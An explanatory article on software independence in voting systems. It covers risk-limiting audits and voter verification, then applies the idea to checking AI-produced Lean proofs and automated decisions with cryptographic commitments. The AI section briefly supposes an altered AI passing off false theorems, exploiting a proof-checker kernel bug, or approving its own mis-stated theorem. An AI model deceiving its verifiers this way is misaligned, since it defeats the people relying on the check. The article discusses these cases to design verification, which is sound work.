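# Software independence: can the principle behind auditable elections make AI decisions verifiable?

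## What software independence requires and where it came from

A voting system is software-independent if people can discover, without trusting the software, that a bug or tampering has produced a wrong election result. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named the property in 2006, and it is now part of the federal guidelines for American voting machines. Researchers have since begun to ask whether the same approach could work for automated decisions and the output of AI systems, which are often harder to inspect than a voting machine.

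### Paperless voting machines

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026), the act set minimum standards for voting systems and created the commission, which runs a certification program. Federal grants under the act also spurred equipment upgrades. Many counties spent the money on direct-recording electronic machines (DREs), touch screens that store each vote in memory and on a removable card. Many of these machines kept no paper record. Voters could see their choices on the screen but not what the machine then wrote to memory, and in a recount officials could only read the same memory again.

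Rivest and Wack (2006) wrote in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* that, with such a machine, officials have to trust that the programmers wrote and tested the software well, that the machine is running the version the laboratory approved, and that nobody has tampered with it. They cited a system that was supposed to hold 10,000 votes but held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election.

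In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, a revised version that he published alone, Rivest (2008) granted that most such software may work perfectly well, but said that it is difficult to convince oneself or anyone else that it does. A voting system has to keep votes secret, resist attack and count accurately, and these demands conflict, which makes the software complicated. Two transposed characters or one uninitialized variable can cause a fault that appears at unpredictable times. Finding every such error is extremely expensive, if it is possible at all, and election offices have little money for testing.

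### The definition

Under Rivest and Wack's definition, a system is software-independent if no "undetected" fault or alteration in its software can make the outcome wrong in a way that is "undetectable".

"Undetected" refers to software faults that nobody has noticed. Rivest put the word in parentheses in 2008 because officials can deal with known faults by other means. "Undetectable" refers to an error in the outcome that nothing outside the software would reveal, however hard people looked.

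A voting system can therefore be software independent even if its software has bugs and the election-night count gives the wrong winner, so long as some record exists that would expose the error. The system qualifies whether or not anyone consults that record. Rivest imagines a state that skips its post-election audit whenever the margin of victory is above 10 percent. If voters there fill in paper ballots and feed them into optical scanners, the system is still software independent because the ballots are available for review, though he added that skipping the audit was a bad idea. Software independence makes it possible to check the result, but the checking itself requires a separate procedure, such as a risk-limiting audit of randomly drawn ballots.

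Electronic poll books record who has turned up to vote. If a poll book makes no paper record as each voter arrives, auditors have to trust its software to tell whether the number of ballots in the box matches the number of people who voted. Rivest therefore classed such poll books as software dependent, even where the ballots themselves are on paper.

Detection does not have to be certain. In some cryptographic voting schemes, a voter catches a misrecorded vote with a probability of at least one half. If the chances are independent, a machine that alters ten votes escapes notice with a probability of at most (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand, so large-scale fraud is very likely to be detected. Systems in which a machine prints a paper ballot rely on a less certain assumption, that enough voters check the printout. Some never do, but Rivest assumes that enough do, and he thought more voter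 education might be needed if that proved false. The 2006 draft warned more bluntly that "software-independence quickly becomes software-dependence" where checking is difficult for voters or auditors.

Rivest and Wack also distinguished strong and weak software independence. A system is strongly software independent if officials can correct a detected error without rerunning the election. It is weakly software independent if they can detect the error but have no way to recover from it. Which form a system has can depend as much on law as on engineering. For example, a touch-screen voting machine may print a paper record for the voter to check. If the paper legally qualifies as a ballot of record, officials can count it in place of the electronic votes, and the system is strongly software independent. If the paper can only be used to show that there was an error, the same machine is weakly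 software independent, and a bad result may require a new election.

### The adversary test

Rivest proposed a thought experiment to decide whether a system qualifies. An adversary has the source code and can secretly replace any of the voting system's software with their own. If the adversary could change the result without fear of detection, the system is software dependent. If a voter, election official, technician, auditor or member of the public could notice the change, it is software independent.

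Rivest also uses the adversary to represent the limits of programming and testing, so it need not be a realistic criminal. He asks the person applying the test to presume that the errors were there from the start and that certification missed them. The test thus treats an honest mistake and an attack the same way, which is sensible because either one harms the loser of an election equally.

Rivest summed up the approach in a maxim, "Verify the election results, not the voting system." Under his definition, the software itself does not count as evidence that the outcome has changed. Rivest excludes it because such evidence is too hard to evaluate, even though an expert could in principle find malicious code by reading the program. Without this restriction, nearly any system would meet the definition, because an inspection that nobody can carry out in practice would count as a way to detect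 changes.

The test covers only whether the outcome is correct. Software that displays one candidate's name in slightly brighter characters may sway voters without violating software independence, because there is no correct outcome to compare against until the voter has chosen. A system can also be software independent for most voters but not for a blind voter, who may need software to read a printed ballot aloud. Rivest and Wack acknowledged this and framed the property in terms of the typical voter.

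### Three substitutes that Rivest rejected

Makers and buyers of paperless machines had other safeguards to point to, and Rivest considered three of them.

In parallel testing, officials set some machines aside during an election, cast scripted votes on them and compare the totals with the script. The 2008 paper warns that malicious code could evade these tests by waiting for a signal from an accomplice among the real voters, perhaps an odd sequence of touches. Without the signal, the machine would count correctly in every test. The 2006 draft had given other objections. Parallel testing can find a fault in the software, but it can't establish whether the fault made the actual result wrong, so officials can only assume the worst and rerun the election. The tests would also have to be very thorough. Rivest and Wack doubted that they would have caught the machine that ran out of room after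 3,000 votes. Pre-election "logic and accuracy" tests have the same weaknesses, and on some systems they ran on separate software from the software that would count the votes.

Rivest and Wack recommended confirming that a machine runs the certified version of its software. This establishes that the right program is present, but certified programs have errors too. The commission still uses such a check. Each manufacturer supplies a "trusted build", a copy of the approved software compiled under controlled conditions, along with a digital fingerprint that officials can use to check the software on their machines.

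The remaining proposal was to run systems from several vendors side by side, each keeping its own record of every vote. Rivest thought it would be difficult in practice to require that different companies build the systems. A voter who uses one program to check another's record is also still relying on software. A later federal working group explained that the analogy with human supervision fails because two programs from separate companies, unlike two people who must both approve a payment, can contain the same components and therefore the same flaw.

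Rivest concluded that it would be reasonable to prohibit software-dependent voting systems. If they were allowed, he wanted their makers to publish the source code and submit a formal proof that it was correct, a standard far above ordinary commercial practice.

### From the 2006 draft to the federal guidelines

The draft of July 28, 2006 was a discussion paper for the Technical Guidelines Development Committee, which advises the Election Assistance Commission on its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG). In 2007 the committee recommended requiring software independence, and the draft guidelines of that August included a definition close to the original.

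The commission did not adopt that draft. It asked the committee for ways to achieve the same goal without requiring a specific technology, which in practice meant without requiring paper. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group*, which followed a committee resolution of July 2010, found that every alternative the group examined either amounted to a requirement for paper or left open the possibility of undetectable errors in recording votes. Its central argument is that only the voter knows whether a record matches what he or she intended, so once the voters have left the building, no audit can find a vote that the machine recorded wrongly but consistently. The group laid out five options, from full software independence to leaving the 2005 guidelines unchanged, and all except software independence left some room for such errors.

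The rule took effect more than a decade later, when the commissioners adopted VVSG 2.0 on February 10, 2021, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). Principle 9 in NIST's published text requires a voting system to be auditable and to enable "evidence-based elections", meaning elections that produce public evidence that the reported winner won. Guideline 9.1, under that principle, restates software independence and extends it to hardware faults. Rivest and Wack had mentioned hardware independence as a possible extension in 2006. Verified Voting, a group that campaigns for auditable elections, welcomed the principle and called it "unacceptably dangerous" for a system to lack software-independent evidence of how people voted.

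### Certification in late 2026

Few systems have met the new standard. The commission accredited the first laboratory to test against it in December 2022 and certified the first system, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0, in July 2025. A Smartmatic system followed that November. In September 2026 the nonprofit VotingWorks (2026) announced certification of the first open-source system. Its executive director, Ben Adida, wrote one of the theses on cryptographic voting that Rivest and Wack cited in 2006. By October 2026, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* listed four systems under VVSG 2.0, including an update of Hart's. Election Systems & Software (ES&S), a major supplier, was still waiting for certification under it. According to ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the systems its customers were using that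 month were certified under the 2005 version.

President Trump removed the commission's remaining members in July 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (2026). The staff can still certify systems, and approved the VotingWorks machine after the removals, but nobody can amend the guidelines until new commissioners take office, according to Stella's *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (2026). That delays a draft version 2.1. A March 2025 executive order, quoted in States United's *State EOs and AGs VVSG Public Comment* (2025), had told the commission to require a paper record that voters can verify and, with an exception for voters with disabilities, to stop the use of ballots that carry the vote in a barcode. Barcodes matter for software independence because voters can read the printed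 names on a ballot but not the code that the scanner counts, so exposing a mismatch requires an audit of the printed names.

Rivest noted in 2008 that most US voters had used optical scanners since the 2006 elections, so the slow pace does not mean that most Americans vote on paperless machines. A scanner that reads hand-marked paper can satisfy his definition whichever version of the guidelines it was built for. Federal law does not require states to follow the guidelines, although many states' own rules require some form of federal testing or certification.

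In the early papers, Rivest expected that testing costs could be "held somewhat in check" once results no longer depended on flawless software, but testing remains expensive. The commission now reports that a new system may have to meet about 1,200 requirements and undergo 6,000 to 8,000 individual tests, and that manufacturers typically pay laboratories about $1 million for them. Much of the testing concerns accessibility, durability and security rather than auditability, and the 2006 draft had predicted that future testing might well cost more.

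### Bruce Schneier, and the step to AI

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argued for much the same safeguards before the term "software independence" existed. In a 2004 essay he called for touch-screen machines to have a paper trail that voters can verify and software open to public scrutiny. In later essays he also called for routine audits of the paper, and in 2018 he argued that an election has to convince the loser as well as be accurate. He puts more emphasis on open software than Rivest, who does not treat the code as evidence about the result.

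Schneier also writes extensively about AI, but he does not appear to have applied software independence to it in print. (Steve Schneider of the University of Surrey, who co-wrote a formal paper on the principle, is a different person.) The closest published work is by others. In *Software Independence Revisited* (2016), Rivest and Virza suggested attaching to a program's output a cryptographic proof that the output is correct, though they had vote counting in mind. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed related techniques in 2017 for decisions a computer makes under a rule fixed in advance, and a 2025 Princeton thesis deals with automated decisions about people.

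## Paper ballots and risk-limiting audits

Even with a software-independent system, people have to keep the paper safe and check it. In 2012 the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner expressed this as "evidence = auditability + auditing", a formula Rivest and Virza later endorsed. A strongly software-independent voting system supplies the auditability, but officials still have to do the auditing. Stark and Wagner also coined the term "evidence-based election". By their standard, officials who cannot give the public convincing evidence of who won have to admit that they can't.

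In the 2016 US presidential election, about three quarters of voters used systems that produced a paper record they could check. But Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017), in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, found that no state had adequate rules for keeping the paper secure, and that none required enough hand checking to show that the machines had identified the right winners. Many states also made it hard for anyone, including the candidates, to check the results against the paper.

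### The compliance audit and the risk-limiting audit

Stark and Wagner's framework has two audits. A compliance audit checks that the paper trail is complete and that nobody has tampered with it. A risk-limiting audit then checks that the paper trail supports the reported winner.

Much of a compliance audit is bookkeeping. In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Appel and Stark (2020) propose that officials confirm that the number of ballots sent to each polling place equals the total cast, spoiled and unused, and that no more ballots came back than there are signatures in the poll book. Officials would also compare the numbers on the ballot-box seals with the log, review surveillance video of the storage room and check that at least two staff members accompanied the ballots whenever they were out of secure storage. The counts have to come from the physical paper, because otherwise the audit would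 rely on the voting system it is meant to check. Without good evidence that the ballots are intact, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" (Lindeman and Stark, 2012), and it could even replace a correct result with a wrong one.

A risk-limiting audit has a known maximum chance, called the risk limit, of letting a wrong outcome stand. If the limit is 5 percent and the reported winner really lost, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects the result. If the reported winner really won, the audit cannot change the outcome. The risk limit applies only when the reported result was wrong, so it is not the chance that the final result is wrong, although people sometimes read it that way.

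Officials could meet this definition without statistics by hand-counting every ballot in a randomly chosen 95 percent of elections. The statistical methods are meant to give the same assurance with much less counting when the reported result is right.

### A ballot-polling audit, step by step

Ballot polling requires little from the voting system. Auditors need the reported result, the paper ballots and a ballot manifest, which lists how many ballots each box contains. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) advises against taking the manifest from the equipment that counted the votes. Officials publish the result before they choose the sample, and in several states they roll dice in public to start the random selection. An attacker therefore cannot program the software to miscount only the ballots that auditors won't examine.

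Suppose a candidate in a two-way race reportedly won a share p of the valid votes, where p is 60 percent. The auditors start a running total at 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the total by 2p, or 1.2, for each vote for the reported winner and by 2(1 − p), or 0.8, for each vote for the loser. A blank ballot leaves the total unchanged. At a risk limit of 5 percent, they can stop once the total reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

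If the first, second and fourth ballots are for the winner and the third is for the loser, the total goes to 1.2, 1.44, 1.15 and then 1.38. Seventeen ballots in a row for the winner would finish the audit. A more typical sample of 150 ballots, with 90 for the winner and 60 for the loser, brings the total to about 20.5, just enough to stop. If the total stays low, the auditors keep drawing ballots, and they can switch to a full count at any point.

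The total measures how much better the reported result explains the sample than a tie would. In a true tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise or lower the total by a fifth, so on average the total doesn't change. It then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and never borrows. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If the reported winner actually lost, the total is even less likely to reach 20. A tie is the wrong outcome that is hardest to tell from a narrow win, so a rule that limits the risk of error in a tie also limits it for every other wrong outcome.

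The same arithmetic gives the expected length of the audit. If the reported share p is right, each ballot adds an average of p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) to the logarithm of the total, which starts at 0 and must reach ln 20, or about 3.0. The average number of ballots needed is therefore ln 20 divided by the average increase per ballot.

| Reported share of the winner | Multipliers | Average ballots at a 5% risk limit |
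|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 and 0.8 | about 150 |
| 55% | 1.1 and 0.9 | about 600 |
| 52% | 1.04 and 0.96 | about 3,750 |
| 50.5% | 1.01 and 0.99 | about 60,000 |

The number of ballots auditors must check depends far more on the margin than on turnout, which does not appear in the calculation. Lindeman and Stark estimated that auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where he had 61.1 percent of 13.7 million ballots, by checking roughly 97 of them at a 10 percent risk limit. Appel and Stark estimated that each ballot takes about two minutes, so checking 600 would take one person about 20 hours. In a very close race or a small town, a full recount may be easier.

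### Larger samples and state practice

Election offices rarely draw one ballot at a time. Opening boxes and coordinating counties takes effort, so they draw hundreds or thousands in a round before doing the arithmetic. This can waste work. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the running total passes the threshold at the 22nd ballot but has fallen back below it by the end of the round, at ballot 40. Auditors who check only at the end of each round of 20 would have to continue to ballot 80. The paper's rules, which are designed for rounds, need about half as many ballots as the usual rule applied in this way. Close races still require many ballots. For a margin of one percentage point and a 10 percent risk limit, Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski (2022) calculated in *PROVIDENCE* that a first round would need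 17,272 ballots to have a 90 percent chance of finishing the audit.

A comparison audit needs fewer ballots than ballot polling because it also uses the scanner's reading of each ballot, which auditors compare with the paper for a random sample. In California's 2018 primary for governor, the closest contest was for second place, with a margin of 8.76 percent of all ballots cast. At a 5 percent risk limit, Appel and Stark expected a comparison audit to need about 80 ballots if it found no errors, against 443 for ballot polling. Most voting systems in use when they wrote could not link a scan to its paper ballot. Some vendors proposed auditing the digital images instead. Appel and Stark likened relying on such records to "asking a defendant whether the defendant is guilty", because the audit would be checking the scanner against its own record.

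By 2020, Colorado, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia required risk-limiting audits by statute, California and Washington authorized them, and thirteen states had run pilots. Some local officials in Colorado said the new audits were easier than the ones they replaced. By 2022, Georgia and Virginia had used ballot polling in statewide audits, and Georgia and Pennsylvania planned to use it that November before certifying results. The workload varies with the method. Auditors examined more than 231,000 ballot cards in Georgia's 2022 audit, and Stark (2023) calculated that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

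### The formal definition of 2023

Rivest and Wack wrote their definition in ordinary language, and it left open what counts as detection. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, replaced it with several mathematical versions. One of them requires that, among the audits available, there is an audit *a* for which the following holds, however people vote, for every altered version of the software and every election E′ run on it:

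result(E′) is a correct result, or Pr(*a*(E′) = F) > p₀

Here F means that the audit reports a wrong outcome, and p₀ is a minimum probability of detection that somebody has to state in advance.

The phrase "among the audits available" means that software independence depends on which audits can be done in practice. A voting system does not qualify if the test it relies on is too expensive, too slow or illegal. A system that fails today could qualify later if someone invents a new forensic method, much as DNA testing changed what criminal investigators could establish.

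Jamroga and colleagues also noticed that a system that rejects every result would satisfy the original wording, read literally, because it never misses an error. They therefore limit false alarms as well. They score a voting system on the largest chance that its audit rejects a correct result and the largest chance that it accepts a wrong one. Tossing a coin instead of auditing makes the two scores add up to exactly 1, so they ask for a sum below 1. Hand-marked paper ballots in secure storage, audited with a 5 percent risk limit, score 0 on the first and 5 percent on the second. An automatic recount of the same ballots scores 0 on both.

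They describe a deliberately weak audit to show why the probability of detection matters. Voters mark paper ballots, a scanner reads them and officials publish the scans. Auditors check that there are as many scans as ballots, recount the scans and compare one randomly chosen ballot with its scan. This is software independent under the 2006 definition, because the audit could in principle expose any altered scan. But if software has altered a fraction d of the scans, the single comparison has only a probability d of detecting it. Comparing n randomly chosen ballots raises the probability to about 1 − (1 − d)^n. If 2 percent of the scans are altered, checking one ballot gives a 2 percent chance of detection, 100 ballots give 87 percent and 150 give 95 percent.

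The same formula explains why comparison audits need to check so few ballots. To turn a tie into a reported 55 percent win, software has to switch at least 5 percent of the votes, and 59 comparisons have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one switched vote. Ballot polling takes about 600 ballots on average for the same race. A real comparison audit needs somewhat more than 59 because it has to tolerate occasional harmless misreadings.

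In their other example, voters scan their ballots and drop them in a box. An official whom everyone trusts counts the paper in private, compares the total with the software's and raises an alarm if they differ. The system is software independent because an honest official would detect any change in the software that altered the total. But the public has no way to check the count, and the official could announce a different winner. Software independence assumes that everything except the software works properly. End-to-end verifiability does not make this assumption. It is a cryptographic design that lets voters check that their own votes were recorded and lets anyone check the count. In its strong form, it implies software independence.

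### Do voters check the printout?

Paper ballots are useful only to the extent that they match what voters wanted. When voters fill in ballots by hand, the match is nearly automatic. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, the state board could interpret all but about 1 vote in 10,000. With a ballot-marking device, the voter chooses on a touch screen and the machine prints the ballot. This method depends on voters reading the printout, because no later audit can catch a wrong name that the voter missed.

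In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested this at mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They modified real voting machines to change one race on every printed ballot. The 241 participants believed they were testing the usability of a new machine. Without any prompting, 40 percent looked over the printout and 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong.

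Prompting helped. When poll workers asked people to review their ballots after voting, an average of 14 percent reported the error. When participants also carried a written list of candidates to vote for, and kept to it, 73 percent did. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledged that a study in a library cannot reproduce the stakes of a real election. But an observational study of a 2018 election in Tennessee also suggests that many voters do not check their ballots carefully. It found that 47 percent of voters did not inspect the printout, and the rest looked at it for an average of 3.9 seconds, on a ballot with 18 contests.

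The replies came mainly from a group at Rice University. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) ran a mock election with 108 participants and concluded that voters mostly can detect changes but mostly do not check. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, by Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which participants had to compare the printout with their list. They made only four errors in 1,440 contests. Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots* offers a reason why voters do not check: fewer than half of the participants realized that officials would count the printed paper as their vote.

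These replies show that voters miss changes because of inattention, not poor eyesight, so better instructions could help a lot. But officials still can't assume that enough voters will check unprompted. Bernhard and colleagues calculated how many complaints officials would receive in a contest with a 1 percent margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. If voters corrected 80 percent of the altered ballots, the smallest successful fraud would produce about 20 complaints per polling place. If they corrected 20 percent, it would produce 1.25. At the 6.6 percent rate from the libraries, the same calculation gives about one complaint for every three polling places.

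A complaint also proves very little, because the voter may be mistaken or lying. Rivest and Virza accept this, since their definition requires misbehavior to be detectable and reportable but does not require tangible proof of it. Appel and Stark consider that too weak and would also require a system to be "contestable" and "defensible". A system is contestable if it can always produce public evidence that a wrong outcome is untrustworthy, and defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence that a correct outcome is correct. They argue that hand-marked paper meets both requirements, given careful procedures, and that machine-marked ballots meet neither. Their standard seems better for an election that has to persuade the loser, although ballot-marking devices remain valuable to voters who cannot easily mark paper by hand.

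### An annulled election

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body of academic cryptographers, had to annul its election. Its members vote online with Helios, an end-to-end verifiable system. Three trustees each held a share of the decryption key, and decrypting the tally required all three shares. One trustee permanently lost theirs, so nobody could find out who had won, even though the encrypted votes were intact. The association held the election again.

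The software had not changed the outcome, so this was not a failure of software independence. In practice, though, the association could detect the problem but not recover the result, as in a weakly software-independent system. It had required all three shares so that no two trustees could together read individual votes. For the new election it required only two, which gave up some protection for secrecy but made recovery possible if one share was missing. Its officers still met the minimum that Stark and Wagner set for an evidence-based election, since they admitted that they could not produce a result.

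### Four conditions for an evidence-based check

Risk-limiting audits may be useful outside elections. In *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits*, Karov and Naor (2023) adapt them to censuses that decide how many seats in parliament each region gets. Many countries already survey a random sample of households again to check the census's accuracy. Karov and Naor use that survey much as an election auditor uses paper ballots, to test whether counting errors could have changed the allocation of seats.

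The work on elections suggests four conditions that any such check must meet. The list combines ideas from these authors, none of whom sets it out in this form.

1. There is a correct outcome that people can define without referring to the software. In an election it is whatever a full and accurate hand count of the paper would show.
2. There is a trustworthy record that the software cannot alter. A hand-marked ballot in a sealed box meets this condition, while a printed ballot that the voter never read does not.
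3. Someone can afford to compare the outcome with the record without relying on the software under test. Auditors may use software of their own, provided that others can repeat the calculation with independently written programs. Random sampling keeps the cost down, but only if nobody can predict the sample.
4. There is still time to correct an error, and someone has the authority to do it. Appel and Stark recommend that audits either finish before officials certify the result or have the legal power to revise it afterwards.

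## AI proofs and committed programs

An election audit compares the result with paper ballots that officials keep apart from the machines. Some computations can produce evidence along with the result, so anyone can check the result without trusting the computer that did the work. AI systems now write mathematical proofs that can be checked this way, and computer scientists have proposed similar evidence for decisions that programs make about people.

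### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions on a set of on-off switches. Each condition involves three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. A puzzle with n switches has 2^n possible settings, about a billion for 30 switches and twice as many for 31.

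Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It held that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn), according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Better algorithms might lower the constant in the exponent, but not arbitrarily close to zero. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume this hypothesis or a stronger one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Researchers used such assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard.

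If we ignore constants and smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^(n · log log n / √(log n)). The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false.

The gain appears only on extremely large puzzles. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves this bound tries every setting if the puzzle has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and conditions). No computer could store a larger puzzle, so nobody can test the gain by running the program, and any assurance has to come from the proof.

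### What Lean checks

Both companies released proofs for Lean, a proof checker. A Lean proof is a computer file containing definitions, a precisely worded theorem and the steps that prove it. Lean accepts the file only if every step follows from stated rules. Ordinary mathematical papers skip steps that experts can fill in, and errors can survive for a long time. Novaknown gives the example of László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it.

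Rivest's adversary test for voting systems also works for AI proofs. Suppose an adversary secretly alters the AI so that it tries to pass off false theorems. The AI can still only deliver a file, and whether Lean accepts it depends only on its contents. If the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only statements that follow from its axioms, no change to the AI can make it accept a false theorem. The altered AI could fail to find a proof, or it could prove a different statement from the one people wanted, but someone reading the theorem could notice that it was the wrong statement.

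This also makes an unreliable AI useful. Three weeks before the refutation, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, noted that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems OpenAI gave it. Failed attempts do little harm if a checker can reject them. But Fortnow marked only some of his listed results as formalized in Lean. Mathematicians have to check the others themselves, which doesn't require trust in the AI but takes much longer.

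### What people still have to trust

Lean checks each step of a proof with a small core program called the kernel. The larger software around it, which helps people and AI systems write proofs, can have bugs without letting a false theorem through. A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through, and an AI that searches hard for anything Lean will accept might find that bug.

The remedy, as with the software that election auditors use for their calculations, is that anyone can write an independent version. Lean's rules are public, and programmers have written separate checkers for them. Writing a Lean checker takes specialist knowledge, though, whereas an observer can redo the calculations in a ballot-polling audit with a pocket calculator. Two checkers that follow the same rules would also share any flaw in the rules.

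Every proof also rests on axioms, which are statements it assumes without proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how its model Claude produced a proof of the theorem in a run of about eleven days, using only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof contains no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader can quickly spot an extra assumption.

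It is harder to tell whether the formal theorem means what people think it does. In Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a familiar formula can have an unfamiliar meaning. A theorem about 3-SAT would be easy to prove but worthless if its definition of time counted a huge calculation as a single step.

OpenAI's Lean theorem differs from the one in its paper. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Lean version has the square of log log n where the paper has log log n. The table shows the number that multiplies n in each version, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored. When this number is above 1, the bound is worse than trying every setting.

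| Number of switches | Multiplier in the paper | Multiplier in the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2^256 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2^(2^24) | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| 2^(2^32) | 0.0005 | 0.016 |

Both multipliers shrink towards zero, so either theorem refutes the hypothesis. A risk-limiting audit is similarly limited, because it confirms the winner but not the exact vote totals.

Another gap was that both companies' Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while their papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed this out on the day of the announcements. By November 6 he had reported machine-checked proofs connecting the two measures, although Claude agents wrote them and some steps remain in prose.

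Someone still has to compare the Lean theorem with the claim in the paper. Anthropic left this to AI models and warned in its documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". If one AI both writes the theorem and approves its wording, an altered AI could get the wording wrong and then approve it. That step depends on software until a person reads the theorem. Anthropic kept the file short so that people could read it. Under Rivest's definition, it is enough that someone could catch the error, but actual assurance requires someone to read the theorem. OpenAI didn't name anyone who had made the comparison for its own proof, but Szeider checked its Lean theorem within a day and found that it correctly states the intended result, with the weaker bound.

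Even apart from the Lean proofs, the evidence is stronger than Novaknown suggested in late November by writing that no person had confirmed either proof. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, whom OpenAI asked to organize a review, had not issued a report by then. But by October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs that the hypothesis is false, and a month later Cook (2026) reported another in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Someone who follows one of these arguments doesn't have to rely on Lean or on either company's wording.

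A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone see why, so the outside review also serves to build understanding. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still had to turn into understanding.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Decisions about people often depend on information that nobody wants to publish, such as a tax record or a lender's scoring model. Two cryptographic tools can show that such a decision followed a rule without revealing the information.

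A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The decision maker runs a secret and some random padding through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then publishes the fingerprint. Other people can't work out the secret from the fingerprint, and the decision maker can't later substitute a different secret that matches it. Without the padding, an outsider could guess likely secrets and check which one produced the published fingerprint.

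A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. Rivest and Virza describe a program P that takes a public input x and a secret input w. The person who runs the program publishes the output z and a proof that z = P(x, w), which anyone can check. In their voting example, x is the encrypted votes, w is the officials' decryption key and P is the program that counts the votes. Observers can confirm the count without trusting the officials' computers or seeing the key.

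The older approach is to prove that the program meets its specification. Rivest and Virza accept that this is possible with a lot of skilled work. But officials would also have to show that the machine was running that program and nothing that interfered with it, which they describe as extremely hard and believed impossible in general. If the proof comes with the output instead, it no longer matters what else was on the machine.

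Many of these systems turn the steps of a computation into equations between polynomials. If a step is wrong, the two sides of some equation are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. A checker that compares them at one random point, out of q possible points, therefore misses the error with probability at most d/q. If d is a million and q is about 2^250, that is less than 1 in 10^69. The checker needs only one point because a wrong step makes the two sides differ at almost every point, whereas an election auditor needs many ballots because altering one ballot leaves the others unchanged.

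The proof shows only that some w exists for which z = P(x, w). That is enough for the vote count, because only the right key fits the encrypted votes. But if a lender's secret input is a scoring model, the proof is too weak, since some model would reject any given applicant. The lender has to commit to its model first, and P has to check that w matches the commitment.

When Rivest and Virza wrote in 2016, the most efficient systems had proofs of a few hundred bytes that took a few milliseconds to check. They also required a setup phase, and mistakes or dishonesty in that phase would make the proofs worthless. Some later systems avoid a secret setup, but their proofs are usually larger.

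### A lottery that applicants can check

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) combine these tools with fair random choices in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article published in final form in 2017. Their aim is procedural regularity, meaning that the same rule, fixed in advance, decided every case. They argue that publishing the source code would not achieve this. Most people can't read code, and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do. Disclosure can also help tax cheats avoid an audit. And someone who has seen the rule may still wonder whether officials used it in their case or "some bureaucrat singled me out on a whim".

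They apply the approach to the US diversity visa lottery. In 2011 the State Department had to void a draw because a programming error had taken about 90 percent of the winners from the first two days of the entry period. Suppose a million people enter a new lottery in which each should have a 1 percent chance. With the tools that Kroll and colleagues describe, it could work like this:

1. The department publishes the lottery program and a commitment to a secret random number, s.
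2. When entries close, it publishes a commitment to the full list, in a form that lets applicants confirm that their own entries are on it.
3. Officials roll dice in public to produce a second number, b.
4. The program mixes s, b and each entry's number to give the entry a score between 0 and 1. Scores below 0.01 win.
5. Each applicant receives the result with a zero-knowledge proof that the published program computed it from the committed s, the public b and the entry on the list.

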